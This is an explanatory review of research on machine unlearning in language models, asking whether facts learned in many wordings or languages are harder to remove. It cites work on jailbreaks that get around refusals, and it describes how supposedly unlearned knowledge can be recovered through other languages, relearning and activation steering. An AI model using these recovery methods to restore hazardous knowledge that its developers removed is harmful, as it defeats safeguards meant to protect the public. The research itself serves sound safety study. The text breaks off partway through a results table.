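# Is knowledge learned in many contexts harder to remove from a neural network?

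## Storing, removing and recovering a fact

Machine unlearning means changing a trained neural network so that it loses chosen knowledge but keeps the rest, without retraining it from scratch. Most current work concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots, which learn facts from very large collections of text. A fact may appear in one sentence or in dozens of different documents, and researchers disagree about whether that variety makes the fact harder to remove.

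Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, taught language models 862 facts about 100 made-up people. One of the facts is that "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father". Because the Perrys are fictional, the fact was unlikely to be in the models' earlier training data, and the experimenters controlled every text in which it appeared. Their dataset, Eval-DU+, also contains paraphrases such as "The father of Reid Perry is Richard Perry". A short biography of Richard Perry gives the fact less directly. It describes him as an airline pilot, born in Maryland in 1956 and married to Parker Ross, and lists Reid among his four children. The dataset is in English, but the same fact can be written in French as *Richard Perry est le père de Reid Perry*.

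Each of these is a different storage context, meaning the wording, format, language or surrounding text in which a fact appeared during training. Storage diversity is the number of different storage contexts a fact appeared in, and repetition is the total number of times it appeared, in any wording. If a network is trained on the first Perry sentence fifteen times, the fact has a repetition of 15 and a storage diversity of 1. With three wordings shown five times each, repetition is still 15 but diversity is 3. Experiments often change both at once. In one set of runs, Wu and colleagues trained one network on a single wording of each fact and another on three wordings of the same facts. Both made five passes over their data, so each fact appeared 5 times for the first network and 15 times for the second.

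### What it means for a network to store something

A neural network consists of simple computing units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by weights, adds up the results and passes a number on. A weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. Llama2-7B, one of the models in the Perry experiments, has about seven billion weights. The numbers the units output while the network processes a text are called activations, and the pattern of activations in a layer is the network's internal representation of that text.

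A language model reads text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every token that might come next. During training, a program feeds it some text and looks at the probability it gave to the token that really followed. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is about 4.6 when the model gave the right token a 1% chance and about 0.1 when it gave 90%. A training step then nudges the weights in the direction that lowers the loss:

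θ ← θ − η · ∇ℓ(θ)

Here θ is the set of all the weights, ℓ is the loss, ∇ℓ is its gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), and η is a small step size. After enough steps on the Perry sentence, the network completes it correctly.

This procedure doesn't reserve any weights for the identity of Reid Perry's father. A step can change a great many weights by tiny amounts, and many of those weights also help to produce other facts. When each fact involves many units and each unit serves many facts, the storage is called a distributed representation. It has no single entry to delete, which is the basic reason unlearning is hard. However, this description is only partly true. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods that look for the weights or layers most responsible for a piece of knowledge and change only those.

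A route is one way of asking a network for a fact and receiving it, such as a particular wording or a pair of query and answer languages. "Who is Reid Perry's father?" is one route. A request to list Richard Perry's children is another, and so is a question in French with an answer in English. Routes need not match storage contexts, because a network can often answer a question in a form that was absent from its training data.

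### Why remove knowledge, and what would count as success

Privacy is the oldest motive for removing knowledge from a model, and copyright is another. European data protection law gives people a "right to be forgotten", and a company that has trained a model on someone's personal data may have to honor it. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, note that Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, a decision a court later overturned, and that several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles.

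Developers may also want to remove knowledge because it is hazardous. They usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can get around a refusal with a carefully built prompt, known as a jailbreak. A model that lacks the knowledge can't reveal it even when jailbroken. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) assembled 4,157 multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry.

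Whoever carries out the unlearning must specify what to remove with a collection of texts called the forget set, and what to keep with another called the retain set. For the Perry fact, the forget set might hold only the original training sentence. Wu and colleagues also tried forget sets made of one or three new wordings of each fact, because a person who asks for removal seldom knows which training texts contained the fact. A forget set's coverage is the share of a fact's routes that it represents. If questions and answers can each be in English or French, there are four language routes, and a forget set of English questions with English answers covers one of them.

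Suppose we want to remove Reid's parentage but keep Richard's job and marriage, which are in the retain set. The biography contains all of these facts, so a method applied to the whole text will tend to weaken all of them. This mixing of knowledge to be removed with knowledge to be kept is called entanglement, and it can occur in the training text or inside the network.

Researchers usually judge removal by comparison with a retain-only model, which is trained in the same way but without the facts to be forgotten. Training such a model would solve the problem, but Qiu and colleagues point out that this is generally infeasible for large models, because the training data is so large and outsiders often cannot access it. It is feasible in small studies, where experimenters train an existing model on a few hundred or a few thousand invented facts and can easily repeat the training with some left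 out.

A retain-only model can still answer some questions about the forgotten subject. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, give figures for MUSE, a benchmark built on news articles and books. On questions about the news articles to be forgotten, the original model scored 63 and the retain-only model, which had never trained on those articles, scored 33. It presumably guessed or drew on related material. Similarly, a network that had never trained on anything about Reid Perry might guess from his surname that his father is one of the Perrys. Successful unlearning should lower a network's score to the retain-only model's level, so a score of zero means the unlearning went too far.

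### TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors

Much of the evidence on unlearning methods comes from TOFU, which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes as the de facto testbed for language models. For *TOFU* (2024), Maini, Feng and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, each with a birthplace, parents, genre, awards and books, and write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. They trained models on all 4,000 pairs. The task is to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of the invented authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data).

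TOFU has two main scores, model utility and forget quality. Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine measurements of how well the network still handles the other invented authors, real authors and general facts about the world, so a single very bad result lowers the whole score sharply. Forget quality is based on the truth ratio, which divides the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a correct one. A network that has learned a fact favors the correct answer and gets a low ratio. The correct answer is a paraphrase, because training inflates the probability of the exact wording the network saw. A statistical test compares the truth ratios of the unlearned network with those of a retain-only model, and its p-value is the forget quality. A value below 0.05 means the test detected a difference between the two, and a value near 1 means it could not tell them apart.

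Maini and colleagues tried four methods, and all did badly. When the networks had to forget 1% of the data, no method reached a forget quality of 0.05. When they had to forget more, some networks reached a high forget quality but lost so much utility that they were useless. One run also showed entanglement, with knowledge of the other invented authors falling sharply along with knowledge of the targets. Knowledge of real authors fell less, and general knowledge hardly changed.

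TOFU typically has one question-and-answer pair for each fact, and its designers had in mind a private individual who appears in a single article. They questioned what it would mean for a model to forget a president or a pop star, who appears in many documents. High scores on TOFU are therefore evidence about removing narrowly stored facts, and may not carry over to facts learned in many contexts. Wu and colleagues later added paraphrases and summaries to make TOFU+.

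### How unlearning methods work

Most removal methods train the network further, using a loss with two parts. The first is low when the network does badly on the forget set, and the second is low when it does well on the retain set. The methods differ mainly in the first part.

Gradient ascent is the simplest. It runs the training step backwards on the forget set, adding the gradient where training subtracts it:

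θ ← θ + η · ∇ℓ(θ)

If p is the probability that the network gives to the answer in the forget set, this amounts to minimizing log p, which has no lower bound. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Negative Preference Optimization* that the updates do not weaken once the network has stopped giving the answer. The weights keep changing, and soon the network's utility drops to zero and its output turns to gibberish. Adding a retain term, a variant known as gradient difference, slows the damage but often does not prevent it. In the TOFU study, one network unlearned with a related method began a sentence about an author's career plans and ended it with "running running running".

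Negative preference optimization, or NPO, is the repair that Zhang and colleagues proposed. It adapts a common form of training in which a model sees a better and a worse answer to the same question and learns to favor the better one. NPO keeps only the worse answer, which here is the text to forget. Writing p₀ for the probability before unlearning began, its forgetting loss is

(2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

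where β is a setting that the user chooses. This loss cannot go below zero, and its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a factor that shrinks as p falls. With β at 1, the factor starts at 1, is about 0.18 when p has dropped to a tenth of its original value, and is about 0.02 at a hundredth. The method eases off as it succeeds. On TOFU, Zhang and colleagues got reasonable results even when half of the data had to go.

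Fan and colleagues found a weakness in the comparison with p₀. NPO tries to widen the gap between the network and its earlier self by much the same amount for every example, however well the network knew that example to begin with. It therefore spends effort on weakly memorized texts that hardly need it and too little on strongly memorized ones, for which forget quality fell almost to zero. That matters here, since a fact that a network has seen more often is usually one that it has memorized more strongly. Their version, SimNPO, drops p₀ and adjusts for the length n of the answer in tokens:

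(2/β) · log(1 + p^(β/n))

They compared the methods on TOFU with 5% of the data to forget:

| Network | Forget quality | Model utility |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Retain-only model | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent | below 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | below 0.01 | 0.56 |
| Training to answer "I don't know" | below 0.01 | 0.57 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 |

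All of these methods work on the probabilities that come out of the network. Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works on the activations inside it. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) gives the loss as

‖h − c·u‖² on forget texts + α · ‖h − h₀‖² on retain texts

where h is the activation pattern at a chosen layer and h₀ is the pattern that the original network produced. The vector u is a random direction, fixed in advance, while c and α are numbers that set the strength of the two terms. Texts about the forgotten subject all end up with nearly the same meaningless internal pattern, and other texts keep the pattern they had.

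Li and colleagues reported encouraging results for CUT, a forerunner of RMU that pushed activations in a "novice" direction rather than a random one. It cut a seven-billion-weight model's accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would give 25%, while the model's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. However, scores in introductory virology and computer security fell sharply, another sign of entanglement. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), standard RMU acts largely along the main directions in which activations vary, and later training can easily reverse changes of that kind.

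A fourth approach is to do arithmetic on the weights. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, trained a copy of a network further on some task and subtracted the original weights from the new ones. The difference is a task vector, and it points in the direction of being better at that task. To unlearn, one trains a copy on the very thing to be forgotten and then moves the original network the opposite way:

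θ_new = θ − λ · (θ_copy − θ)

with λ setting how far to go. In an image-recognition network, this cut average accuracy on the target tasks from 64.8% to 19.0% and cost less than three points on a control task. Gradient ascent drove the targets lower still, to 3.9%, but the control task collapsed from 75.5% to 16.3%.

Those targets were whole skills, such as reading traffic signs, and the method seems to work poorly for removing the contents of particular texts. When Fan and colleagues tested task vectors on news articles, the score for knowledge of the articles fell only from 63 to 59, and word-for-word recall went up. This matters for the Perry experiments because Wu and colleagues used gradient ascent and task vectors there, and none of the newer methods.

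### Removal and suppression

Suppose someone runs one of these methods on the Perry fact, and the network now answers "Who is Reid Perry's father?" with "I don't know." The network may have no more trace of the fact than a retain-only model has. Or it may have learned to decline that question, but would still put Reid among the children if asked to continue Richard Perry's biography. The second case is suppression, in which the network stops giving the answer although the knowledge is still in its weights. Removal means that nobody can recover the knowledge from the network more easily than from a retain-only model.

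Suppression can be hard to spot from answers alone. Maini and colleagues warn that a network may start to answer wrongly while giving the true answer the same probability as before. Suppression is plain from the design of some methods that Qiu and colleagues describe, which leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on module to do the forgetting. Anyone who can switch the module off recovers the original network with all its knowledge.

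The useful measure is therefore recoverability, or how much of the supposedly removed knowledge someone can bring back and how much effort it takes. Rephrasing a question takes almost no effort. Further training on part of the forget set takes more. When Fan and colleagues did this with a fifth of TOFU's forget set, forget quality declined for both NPO and SimNPO, but more slowly for SimNPO. A network can pass every such test and still contain knowledge that an untried method could recover, so Xu and colleagues would limit any claim of removal to the paths and conditions tested.

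Researchers disagree about whether learning a fact in many contexts makes it harder to remove. Some expect that it does, because each extra context may leave another route to the fact. The theory of encoding variability similarly holds that people more easily retrieve memories formed in varied contexts because more cues lead to them. Others conclude that it makes removal easier, chiefly because Wu and colleagues could usually unlearn facts more selectively when the network had learned them in several wordings. Still others think the outcome depends mostly on the removal request: how many of the fact's routes the forget set covers, and how entangled the fact is with knowledge the network must keep.

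## The view that varied storage makes knowledge harder to remove

The psychological theory of encoding variability proposes that learning something in varied contexts protects the memory of it, which gives a reason to expect the same of neural networks. Studies of people have produced mixed evidence. The closest evidence for machines comes from networks that learned the same facts in several languages.

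### Encoding variability in people

In the 1950s the American psychologist William Estes described a learning situation as a large collection of small elements, such as a noise in the corridor, the color of a wall or a passing thought. Only a sample of them registers at any moment, and what a person is learning becomes connected to that sample. The person later recalls it more easily if many of the elements then present are connected to it. Suppose there are 100 elements and 20 register at a time. One study session connects 20. A second session straight afterwards, with the same 20 still present, connects no more. If the second session has a fresh random sample, about 16 of its 20 elements will be new, which brings the expected total to 36. After n sessions, each with a fresh random sample, the expected share of connected elements is 1 − (1 − 0.2)^n.

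Edwin Martin used the term "encoding variability" in the title of a 1968 paper on how people learn pairs of items. In 1972, Gordon Bower wrote of "random contextual drift", the gradual change in context that happens even if an experimenter doesn't arrange it. Drift would explain why people remember a word better when some time passes between two presentations of it. Arthur Glenberg added a condition in 1979. Zawadzka, Baloro and colleagues (2021) explain in *On the memory benefits of repeated study with variable tasks* that he divided a memory into information about the surroundings, about relations among the things studied, and about the thing itself. Different tests draw on different kinds of information, so varied study should help only when it enriches the kind that the test draws on.

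In the best-known experiment, Smith, Glenberg and Bjork (1978), in *Environmental context and human memory*, had 16 students study a list of 40 common four-letter nouns twice, three hours apart. One room was small, cluttered and windowless, and the words appeared on slides. The other was a tiny compartment overlooking a courtyard, where a recorded voice read the words. The experimenter also dressed differently in each room. Half of the students studied in the same room both times, and the other half studied once in each. Three hours later, all of them took a surprise recall test in a large classroom that resembled neither room. Students who had studied in one room recalled 15.9 words on average, and those who had studied in two recalled 24.4.

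Smith and colleagues considered several explanations. The students might have formed a separate set of memories in each room and searched both, or they might have formed a single memory of each word with more cues attached to it. Someone able to erase memories would have to erase two for each word in the first case, but only one in the second.

The effect has held up in part. Imundo, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Where and How to Learn*, ran two larger experiments with two days between sessions. In one, with 106 students, those who restudied a word list in a new place later recalled 35% of it, against 28% for those who returned to the same place, but this difference could have been due to chance. In the other, with 203 students and an analysis plan registered in advance, the figures were 26% and 14%, a statistically significant difference. Changing places did not help students whose second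 session included a recall test. In the smaller experiment it reduced their final recall from 37% to 18%, apparently because they could recall so little in the new place that they got little practice.

Other kinds of variety have often failed to improve memory. Postman and Knecht (1983) showed people each word three times, either in the same sentence or in three different sentences, and the different sentences did not improve recall. This is a problem for the analogy, because training a network on paraphrases is more like changing the sentence than changing the room. Zawadzka and colleagues also describe an experiment by Young and Bellezza (1982), in which people judged either the size or the pleasantness of each word. People remembered words better when they made the same judgment twice than when they made two different judgments. In their own ten experiments, Zawadzka and colleagues found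 that the benefit of variety depended on the number of study rounds and on whether the test drew on the meaning of the words.

*Variation in encoding context benefits item recognition* (Salan, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a consensus that varying the context does not reliably improve recall. But the researchers found a consistent benefit in four experiments where people only had to recognize words they had studied. This pattern fits Glenberg's condition better than it fits a general rule that varied contexts strengthen memory.

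All of these experiments measured ordinary recall and recognition, and nobody was trying to make the participants forget. Resistance to deliberate removal is a different matter, and research on extinction and relearning is more directly relevant to it. Encoding variability is therefore mainly the source of an argument about networks that still has to be tested on them.

### From many contexts to surviving routes

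Training on a fact in a new context teaches a network to produce it from new cues, so a fact with high storage diversity should have more routes leading to it. An unlearning method targets the routes that the forget set represents. It may weaken others as a side effect, but its loss doesn't require that, so some routes will tend to survive, and one is enough to recover the fact. If a network learned Reid Perry's parentage from an English sentence, a French sentence and his father's biography, a forget set made from the English sentence could leave the other two routes intact.

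Suppose that a fact has m routes, and that each survives unlearning with probability s, independently of the rest. All of them fail with probability (1 − s)^m, so the probability that at least one survives is

1 − (1 − s)^m

This has the same form as the expression for Estes's connected elements. If s is 0.2, meaning that a method removes any given route four times out of five, a fact with one route survives 20% of the time. A fact with three routes survives about 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), and a fact with ten survives about 89% of the time.

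Everything here depends on independence. If all the routes pass through one stored record, and unlearning either destroys that record or leaves it whole, the routes survive or fail together and the probability stays at 20% however many there are. An intermediate case is easy to work out. Let the shared record survive with probability 0.4, and let each route to a surviving record stay open with probability 0.5. Any single route still survives 20% of the time, but extra routes now help much less:

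| Number of routes | Independent routes | Partly shared record | Fully shared record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

With a partly shared record the probability can never exceed 0.4, because no route is any use once the record has gone.

The formula also assumes that s stays fixed as m grows. But training in varied contexts might change how the network stores the fact, and so how well each route withstands unlearning. To cancel the advantage of ten independent routes, s would have to fall from 0.2 to about 0.02. Experiments would have to test whether anything like that happens.

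### Facts taught in three languages

The closest test of this argument is *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* by Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026). They translated TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors, from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They taught these facts to two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B, in one language or several. They then made the models unlearn two of the authors, again in one language or several, and asked about those two in all five languages.

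For unlearning they mainly used direct preference optimization, the method NPO derives from, which trains a network on better and worse answers. The better answer was a reply such as "I'm not sure" and the worse one was the truth. A penalty discouraged changes in the network's answers about the other authors. A separate language model judged, on a scale up to 100, whether each answer and the true answer implied each other. Human annotators agreed with its judgments 89% of the time.

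One Qwen network learned the facts in English, Chinese and Russian. Unlearning in English cut its English score by 93 points, its Chinese score by 9 and its Russian score by 4. The table gives the scores that remained after each removal request. Each is the starting score minus the average drop over five choices of authors.

| Language of the forget set | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese | Asked in Russian |
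|---|---|---|---|
| None (before unlearning) | 97 | 97 | 87 |
| English | 4 | 88 | 83 |
| Chinese | 87 | 10 | 85 |
| Russian | 88 | 92 | 24 |
| English and Chinese | 0 | 5 | 71 |
| English and Russian | 1 | 77 | 3 |
| Chinese and Russian | 60 | 4 | 6 |
| All three | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The network that underwent unlearning in English still answered questions in Russian about the two authors nearly as well as before. Someone who tested it only in English would conclude that it had forgotten them.

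These results strengthen the argument in one way, because it holds even if the routes are not independent. The chance that at least one route survives is at least as high as the chance that the most durable route survives. If questions in Russian work about 95% as well after unlearning in English as they did before, the fact remains easy to recover, however closely the routes are connected.

The same results also show that the routes are connected. Unlearning in Chinese alone lowered the English score by 10 points and unlearning in Russian alone lowered it by 9, but unlearning in both lowered it by 37. The connection was clearer in a Qwen network that had learned the facts in all five languages. Unlearning in English lowered that network's German score by 45 points and its Turkish score by 49, but its Chinese score by only 8. When the forget set was in English, Chinese and Russian, scores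 also fell steeply in the two languages it left out, from 95 to 11 in German and from 92 to 17 in Turkish.

Switching languages is also an unusually large change of context. A French sentence and its English translation share few words, whereas two English paraphrases may differ by only a word or two. Results across languages therefore probably overstate how separate the routes are when only the wording differs.

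### Facts taught in one language

Xiang and colleagues ran the same tests on Qwen networks that had learned the facts in a single language. The network trained in English scored 93 on English questions and between 10 and 15 on questions in the other four languages. Unlearning in English lowered its English score by 90 points, whereas the same English forget set left most of the knowledge in the network taught in English, Chinese and Russian. This difference looks like strong support for the view that variety protects knowledge.

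Narrow storage gave little protection against a badly chosen forget set, however. When the forget set was in one of the other four languages, the English-taught network lost only 7 to 17 points on English questions. Results varied a good deal from one pair of languages to another:

- A network taught in German lost 41 of its 90 points on German questions after unlearning in English, and 3 after unlearning in Chinese.
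- A network taught in Turkish lost 55 of its 99 points on Turkish questions after unlearning in English, though it had scored only 11 on English questions to begin with.
- A network taught in Chinese lost nothing measurable on Chinese questions when the forget set was in English, German, Russian or Turkish.

Xiang and colleagues conclude that unlearning carries over best between languages that share both a script and a family, as English and German do. It also tends to carry over better from languages that were common in the model's original training data.

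### Was the fact available in the other languages to begin with?

One objection to comparing the network taught in English with the one taught in three languages is that the first could barely answer questions in Chinese or Russian even before unlearning, so its low scores afterwards do little to show how easily unlearning removed anything. On this reading, the second network had just learned more, and the experimenters tried to remove only a third of what they had taught it.

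One response is that the low scores understate how many facts the English-taught network could retrieve. When Xiang and colleagues asked it questions in the other languages but told it to answer in English, its score rose by 61 points for German questions and by 27 to 30 points for Chinese, Russian and Turkish ones. The network could often retrieve the fact when asked in another language but had trouble answering in that language. Across all the pairs they tested, larger gains of this kind correlated with stronger carry-over of unlearning, with a coefficient of 0.50.

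Gemma allows a fairer comparison because it transferred what it learned across languages much more readily. After training in English alone, it scored 86 in German and 47 in Russian. The table compares that network with a Gemma network trained in all five languages. Both then unlearned the same kind of facts from an English forget set.

| Asked in | Taught in English only: before and after | Taught in five languages: before and after |
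|---|---|---|
| English | 97, then 3 | 92, then 0 |
| German | 86, then 13 | 97, then 27 |
| Russian | 47, then 7 | 97, then 58 |
| Turkish | 31, then 2 | 82, then 6 |
| Chinese | 12, then 8 | 90, then 79 |

The German results answer the objection most directly. The network taught only in English could answer most German questions before unlearning, and English unlearning removed 85% of that ability. When the network had also been trained on German, the loss was 72%. The gap was much wider in Russian, where the loss was 85% without direct training and 40% with it. When the network can answer in another language only by carrying over what it learned in English, English unlearning seems to remove most of that ability too. Direct training in the other language makes the ability more durable.

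That is probably the best evidence for the view, but it has clear limits. Each Gemma figure comes from a single run. Turkish doesn't fit the pattern, since both networks lost about 93% of their Turkish score. A network taught in five languages also sees each fact five times as often, so repetition may explain some of the protection. However, the extra exposure in other languages did not protect the English route, which fell to zero or close to it in both networks.

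### The same test with ten languages

Another way to meet the objection is to start from a network that knows the facts equally well in every language. Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, taught TOFU to Aya-Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, in ten languages: English, French, Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Farsi, Korean, Hindi, Hebrew and Indonesian. Before unlearning, the average probability that it gave to the correct answers about the two authors to be forgotten was between 0.90 and 0.98 in every language. (They adjusted the probabilities for the length of the answer.)

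They then used gradient difference to unlearn the two authors in English. The probability of the answers fell to 0.00 in English but stayed well above the level of a retain-only model in the other nine languages. In those nine, it ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.86 in Hindi, compared with 0.10 and 0.31 for the retain-only model. One of the authors, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, had supposedly won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize. The unlearned network invented a "Pearl of the Persia award" when asked about his awards in English, but named the Prix Goncourt when asked in French.

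Two other methods gave a similar pattern at different strengths. Gradient difference with an extra penalty for drifting from the original model left between 0.13 and 0.79 in the nine languages. NPO left between 0.68 and 0.96, but it removed less overall and left 0.25 in English too. Forgetting transferred somewhat better between languages with similar grammar, though the correlations were modest (0.35 to 0.40).

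The study by Farashah and colleagues answers the objection about starting points, because the network could recall the facts in all ten languages before unlearning. It cannot show that learning the facts in many languages made them harder to remove, because the researchers did not train a comparison network in only one language.

A second experiment in the same study is evidence against this view. Farashah and colleagues tried to remove national stereotypes that the model had learned in its original training, presumably from many texts in many languages. They trained it in English to answer "Unknown" to multiple-choice questions such as which nationality a wealthy person has. Stereotyped answers became much less frequent in all ten languages. If varied storage always left the model other ways to reach the stereotypes, training in English should have had less effect in the other languages.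 However, choosing "Unknown" is a general habit that could spread across languages without removing the stereotypes. Farashah and colleagues found that the model also gave neutral answers to unrelated questions when there was no penalty to prevent this.

### What unlearning changed inside the network

Xiang and colleagues examined a Qwen network's activations to find out why forgetting in English would leave the Russian answer intact. They gave the network the same question in two languages and measured, at every layer, how closely the activation patterns at the last token pointed in the same direction. In the early and middle layers, questions with the same meaning had closely aligned patterns, and unlearning hardly changed that. They also compared each question's pattern before and after unlearning. The two stayed very similar through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, with a somewhat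 larger change for Chinese, and then diverged sharply.

Xiang and colleagues interpret their results to mean that unlearning mostly affects the late layers, where the network turns an internal representation into words of a particular language. The fact itself would remain in the middle layers, and each additional language would add another route from the fact to an answer that unlearning has to block. This resembles the explanation of the two-room experiment in which each word has a single memory with extra cues. Xiang and colleagues caution that even unrelated questions produce fairly similar patterns, and that similarity does not prove that the network is using the same stored fact.

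A more direct test was to try to bring the knowledge back. They first took the network as it stood before unlearning and made it unlearn a different set of authors. The average difference in activations between that network and the original gave a direction, g, for each layer, which should capture the general effect of unlearning without containing any of the facts they hoped to recover. They then ran the network that had unlearned the target authors, and in a few consecutive layers shifted its activations h the opposite way:

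h ← h − α · ‖h‖ · g

Here ‖h‖ is the size of the activation pattern and α sets the strength of the push. The push recovered about 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and about 90% in Gemma, with no further training. Pushes of the same size in random directions recovered much less. A direction computed from English questions also worked for the other languages, though less well for some.

Both percentages are upper limits, because Xiang and colleagues used the same questions to choose the strength and position of the push and to measure recovery. An attacker would also need access to the network's activations, which a user of an ordinary chatbot does not have. Still, recovery on this scale means that much of the knowledge that seemed to have been removed was only suppressed. It doesn't show that variety was responsible, because facts taught only in English came back too, and Xiang and colleagues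 did not compare recovery between networks taught in one language and those taught in several.

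## The view that varied storage makes knowledge easier to remove

The opposite view is that varied wordings lead a network to store a fact in a more orderly way, which gives an unlearning method a clearer target. This view is based on a 2023 finding about how networks learn facts and on experiments in which Wu and colleagues taught networks about invented people, including the Perry family.

### Biographies in one wording and in five

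Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, asked whether a network that has memorized a text can also answer questions about it. They invented 100,000 people and wrote six sentences about each, giving their birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained a small language model, with 124 million weights, on these biographies alone. Then they trained it further on questions about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half.

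When each person had a single biography, with the facts always in the same order, the network learned the texts almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. When each person had five biographies, with different wordings and the sentences shuffled, it answered 96.6% correctly. Each person appeared about 540 times in training in both cases, so repetition can't explain the difference. Much of the benefit came from shuffling. Five wordings in a fixed order raised accuracy to 41%, while five different orders of the same six sentences raised it to 70%.

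To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations. They fed biographies to each network and checked how early in the text a probe could predict each fact. In the network trained on one biography per person, a probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time, close to guessing, until the words just before the employer's name. The network had apparently learned something like "born on October 2, 1996, and studied at MIT, therefore works at Meta". In the network trained on five shuffled biographies per person, the probes could predict all six facts almost perfectly before the text had mentioned any of them, because that network had tied the facts to the person's name.

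Varied biographies of some people also improved accuracy on others. When Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five shuffled biographies each, whom they called celebrities, accuracy on the people with only one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Accuracy was also high without varied biographies when the researchers mixed questions about half of the people into the original training. A network with one biography per person then correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half.

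### Later tests of the finding

Later work supports the general idea but suggests that paraphrasing alone has a smaller effect in some conditions. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) note that earlier studies disagree about the benefit of paraphrasing. They taught existing models the contents of 36 recent documents (computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports) and kept the amount of relevant text the same in every condition.

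In a run that closely imitated the original training of a seven-billion-weight model, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the documents rose from 34.3% to 37.2% when the model trained on the original texts, to 37.5% when it also trained on nine paraphrases, and to 42.3% when it trained only on blog posts, textbook chapters and question-and-answer pages about the same material. New explanations of the material therefore helped more than new wordings. Lee and colleagues also found that paraphrasing helped only when batches, the sets of texts a network processes before each update of its weights, were small. Wu and colleagues used batches of 16 or 32 texts, far fewer than developers use to train a large model from scratch, so any benefit they found may not carry over to that kind of training.

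### Why an orderly record might be an easier target

Suppose a network has learned Forger's employer only as the phrase that follows her degree in her biography. Someone who wants to remove the fact doesn't have the biography, so they write a new sentence for the forget set, "Anya Briar Forger works for Meta Platforms." Gradient ascent on that sentence makes the network less likely to complete it, but may barely affect the associations that produce the employer when the network continues the biography. If the network has instead tied the employer to her name, both texts rely on the same association, so weakening it for one should weaken it for the other.

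On this view, all the routes to a piece of knowledge lead to one shared record, so extra routes give no extra protection. Variety would also make the record itself easier for removal to reach, so any given route would be less likely to survive. Wu and colleagues suggest that this should matter most when the removal request is worded differently from the training text.

But the orderly network ties all six of Forger's facts to her name, which may make the fact about her employer easier to find but harder to remove without damaging the one about her birthplace. Wu and colleagues cite Allen-Zhu and Li's finding to explain why single facts were so hard to remove from networks that had learned them from paragraphs containing many facts. The case for the view therefore depends on what happens in practice.

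### One description against three

In the June 2025 version of their study, Wu and colleagues used two sets of facts, one about the Perrys and other invented people and one about the invented authors in TOFU. For each set, they trained one network on a single description of each fact and another on three paraphrases of each fact. They used Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Gemma2-2B for the facts about people, and only Llama2-7B for the facts about authors. They then tried to remove 100 of the facts about people and 40 of the facts about authors.

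They used gradient ascent and task vectors, each with three kinds of forget set: the exact training texts, one new wording of each fact, and three new wordings of each.

Wu and colleagues measured a network's knowledge of the people by the probability it gave to a key word at the end of a sentence, such as "father" in "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father". For facts about the authors, they used the probability of the whole answer. For both groups, they used the training wordings to test memorization, and wordings that had appeared in neither training nor unlearning to test whether the network could still produce the fact in a new form.

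### How to read a trade-off curve

A single score after unlearning would mean little, because applying any method more strongly removes more of the target knowledge and does more damage elsewhere. Wu and colleagues therefore ran each method at many strengths, with gradient ascent going from 0 to 75 steps. They plotted each strength as a point, with the average score on the facts to be forgotten on the horizontal axis and the average score on the facts to be kept on the vertical axis.

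The resulting trade-off curve starts at the upper right, with the network before unlearning. Ideal unlearning would move the point straight left, removing the target facts and keeping the others. A method that damaged everything equally would move it diagonally to the bottom left. The closer a curve comes to the upper left, the more selective the unlearning.

Norm-AUC, short for normalized area under the curve, expresses this as a number. It divides each score by its value before unlearning, so that every curve starts at (1, 1), and then takes the area under the curve. Perfect selectivity gives 1, and equal damage to both groups of facts gives 0.5. Suppose 70% of the other knowledge remains when half of the target knowledge is gone, and the curve runs in straight lines from (1, 1) to that point and then to (0, 0). The area is then 0.60. It would be 0.62 if 74% remained and 0.63 if 76% remained.

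Plain AUC uses the undivided scores. It adds a straight line from (1, 1) to the start of each curve so that all curves start at the same point, and takes the area under the line and curve together.

### The results

Wu and colleagues compared a network taught one wording with a network taught three, across the four pairings of models and facts, two methods and three forget sets. They scored each of these 24 comparisons with both measures, which gives 48 results. On unseen wordings, they report that the network taught three wordings did as well or better in 44 of the 48, but their table shows it doing worse in five, so the count should be 43. On training wordings, they report 39 of 48, which matches the table.

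These are some of the results for unseen wordings. The first figure in each pair is for the network taught one wording, and the second is for the network taught three.

| Model and facts | Method | Forget set | Norm-AUC | AUC |
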